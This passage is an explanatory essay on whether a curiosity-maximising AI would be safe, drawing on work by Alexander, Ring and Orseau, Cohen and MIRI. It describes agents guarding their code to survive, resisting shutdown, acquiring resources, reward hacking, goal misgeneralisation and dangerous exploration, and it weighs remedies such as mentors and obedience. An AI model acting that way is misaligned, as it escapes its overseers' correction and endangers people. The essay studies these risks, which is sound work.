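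Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agents' code. The reward-maximising agent then behaves as if its only purpose were to survive, because the box keeps supplying reward as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but it still has to explore because it learns nothing just by surviving.

### Training can produce a different goal

So far the system has pursued exactly the score its designers wrote. But training only makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score, and several goals can produce the same behaviour. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines that Musk rewards an AI for every action that looks curious. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It passes every test of curiosity, but it could have learned any of these goals:

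| What the AI has learned to pursue | What it might do once it is powerful |
|---|---|
| Knowing where every atom in the solar system is, weighted by human interest | Empty the solar system, so that it can be certain |
| Learning about things that exist, but not about things that don't exist yet | Stop people from having children, who only complicate matters |
| Observing whatever is most complex by some formal measure | Replace people with random noise |

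Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "curiosity-superstimulus" that people would find very boring, like the noise in the last row. He also speculates that goals close to curiosity, but not quite the same, are unusually bad because many of them involve taking people apart.

A formula does better here than a human judging which actions look curious. If the reward is information gain and the training includes a source of noise, an AI that seeks out noise will score poorly and the updates will correct it. But this only works for situations that occur often enough in training to affect what the AI learns.

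*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) separates reward hacking, in which an agent optimises a reward that differs from the true one, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent pursues goals at odds with the training objective. The encryption box is an example of reward hacking, and Alexander's examples are mostly goal misgeneralisation. Even a system that stares at encryption boxes could be dangerous, because more computers would let it run more boxes, and it would get no reward if somebody switched it off. MIRI argues that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and resist being shut down.

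*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied the problem in small mazes. The agent is supposed to reach a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in a corner during training. If the cheese is somewhere else in one maze out of 1,000, an agent that always goes to the corner still gets 99.9 per cent of the possible reward, so training does little to change it. When the cheese is usually elsewhere, the agent still navigates well but goes to the wrong place.

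The proposed remedy selects training mazes by regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. Selecting for high regret therefore favours mazes that distinguish the two goals. Agents trained on these mazes were less likely to learn the wrong goal.

To test for curiosity in this way, developers would have to build situations in which curiosity and its near misses lead to different actions. This is easy in the cheese example. For the first row of the table, the AI would have to be able to empty the solar system, so developers could only run the test in a simulation.

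### Would a curious AI keep humans?

Musk's argument that a curious AI would be safe assumes that the AI would find humans interesting, that it would preserve what it finds interesting, and that the people it preserved would have good lives.

Musk usually argues that Earth is much more interesting than Mars, which is boring because it consists of rocks. Patel accepted this on the Dwarkesh Podcast but objected that humans would also have to be more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that variety matters as well as quantity. He said that eliminating humanity would provide material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical, and would lose the information associated with humanity. Patel replied that the AI could make a million different varieties of robot.

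Musk is right that people's bodies contain very little useful material. A system that could use the whole solar system would also lose little by leaving Earth alone, since the planet receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Even a slight interest in humans would be enough reason to do so. But a system that hasn't yet spread beyond Earth would give up far more. The formulas also reward what the system can still learn from a thing, not how complex or remarkable it is. Alexander points out that the most unpredictable part of a human might be the way fingerprints form, in which case the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and lose interest in the rest.

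Being curious about something doesn't reliably protect it, either. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander notes, and this is rarely good for the flies. An efficient way to study humans might be to dissect a few thousand and then simulate, perhaps crudely, how people behave in different circumstances. A subject also stops raising the system's score once the system has learned it. Scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments, including ones that measured how long rats struggle before they drown.

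Musk's best answer is that a curious AI would want to see where humanity goes. A scan of everybody alive today doesn't contain the next thousand years of history, and a simulation might get them wrong. That is a good reason to keep a real civilisation, provided the score gives the question enough weight for long enough. But the AI can also influence humanity's future, just as it can influence the population of the village. If the score rewards correct predictions, the AI could score higher by controlling people than by watching them.

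Even if the AI keeps humans, they may not live well. Alexander writes that it might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. Patel gave a milder example in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, saying that humans try to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to give them protected areas. Asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, he said that an AI with the right values would care about expanding human civilisation, and that Iain Banks's Culture novels come closest to showing a good outcome.

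The chimpanzee example supports Patel more than Musk. Researchers experimented on captive chimpanzees for decades because they learned so much from them, and the United States largely stopped because people thought it was wrong, not because there was nothing left to learn. By "the right values", Musk seems to mean a similar moral judgment, but his argument was supposed to derive that from curiosity.

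Patel also pointed out that people discovered new physics while working for the Nazi and Soviet governments, so being truthful about physics doesn't make it good for someone to have power. Musk answered that scientists stuck in such a system don't necessarily believe in it. This may be true of many of them, but it doesn't explain why an AI that seeks the truth would come to care about people.

Musk told Patel that these things are "only probabilities", and that making understanding part of the mission is better than not trying. He also thinks humans can't keep control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, so they can only choose its goal. Even a small chance of a good outcome would then be worth having, but that is no reason to prefer curiosity to a goal that explicitly includes people's welfare.

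### The danger of exploring

A curious system could do great harm, even without an odd goal, by trying things whose effects it doesn't know. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about this for agents with an outside reward. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every world a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, regardless of earlier mistakes. They show that an agent that explores enough to meet this standard will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. They count the second outcome as incapacitation because the agent would lose most of its other abilities too.

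Suppose the agent has pressed a red button 50 times with bad results and decides never to press it again. In some possible world that has looked the same so far, the 51st press brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that must eventually do well in every possible world therefore has to press again. The same argument applies after the 51st press, and to every other plan the agent could carry out, so it ends up trying everything again and again. If each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 presses and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000.

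The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world brings nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have tried it.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with a pure-curiosity objective, because it has no outside reward to miss. The information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues does avoid inescapable traps, but only because they would limit what it could still learn. If it had 3,000 bits left to learn, it would decline an experiment that would teach it 20 bits but had a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, because the expected loss is 30 bits. With only 1,000 bits left, it would go ahead, because the expected loss falls to 10 bits.

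Now suppose the experiment can't hurt the agent but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody on Earth. People count in this calculation only as a subject of study. If they account for 100 of the remaining bits, the expected loss is 1 bit, and the agent runs the experiment.

### Putting limits on curiosity

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. The higher the expected information gain from a period of exploration, the more likely Mentee is to hand control to the mentor. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a small simulated world where some mistakes were irreversible, Mentee did better than both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

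The mentor doesn't need to recognise every danger. A pilot, for example, will never try most of the long, strange sequences of actions that could crash a plane, even without being able to say which ones are dangerous. The drawback for science is that the system explores only what the mentor would try. Mentee also gets its goal from an outside reward, and uses information gain only to decide when to ask for help.

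Developers could keep curiosity as the goal and subtract a penalty for harm:

reward = bits learned − μ × harm

But this lets the system trade harm for learning. If the penalty for injuring one person is 1,000 bits, an experiment that teaches 5,000 bits raises the score even if it injures four people. Any trick that inflates the learning term, such as the encryption box, makes the penalty matter less. A fixed limit on harm avoids the trade-off, but the limit still needs a definition. MIRI describes how a penalty for changing the world could lead an AI that cures a patient's cancer to make sure the patient dies anyway, so that the death statistics stay the same.

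Making the system search less hard may help. Yudkowsky lists mild optimisation, which means stopping well short of the maximum, and giving the system tasks of limited scope. He doesn't think either is enough alone. A system that has to settle one question about one compound, on a fixed budget, would gain little from an encryption box. But the question is then a task set from outside, and curiosity is a way of completing it. Bengio's Scientist AI removes the policy and keeps only the predictor.

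Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, would start with an AI that follows orders. Musk could order it to be as curious as possible, then order it to stop if it began dissecting people. If curiosity were its final goal, he would have no such chance to correct it. An obedient AI is also useful for ordinary work while it is still weak, which gives developers more opportunities to find mistakes. Musk would probably answer that no order will restrain a system far more intelligent than humans. But that objection also applies to his own plan to remind Grok to expand human consciousness, and the ability to stop an AI is very useful until it becomes that intelligent.
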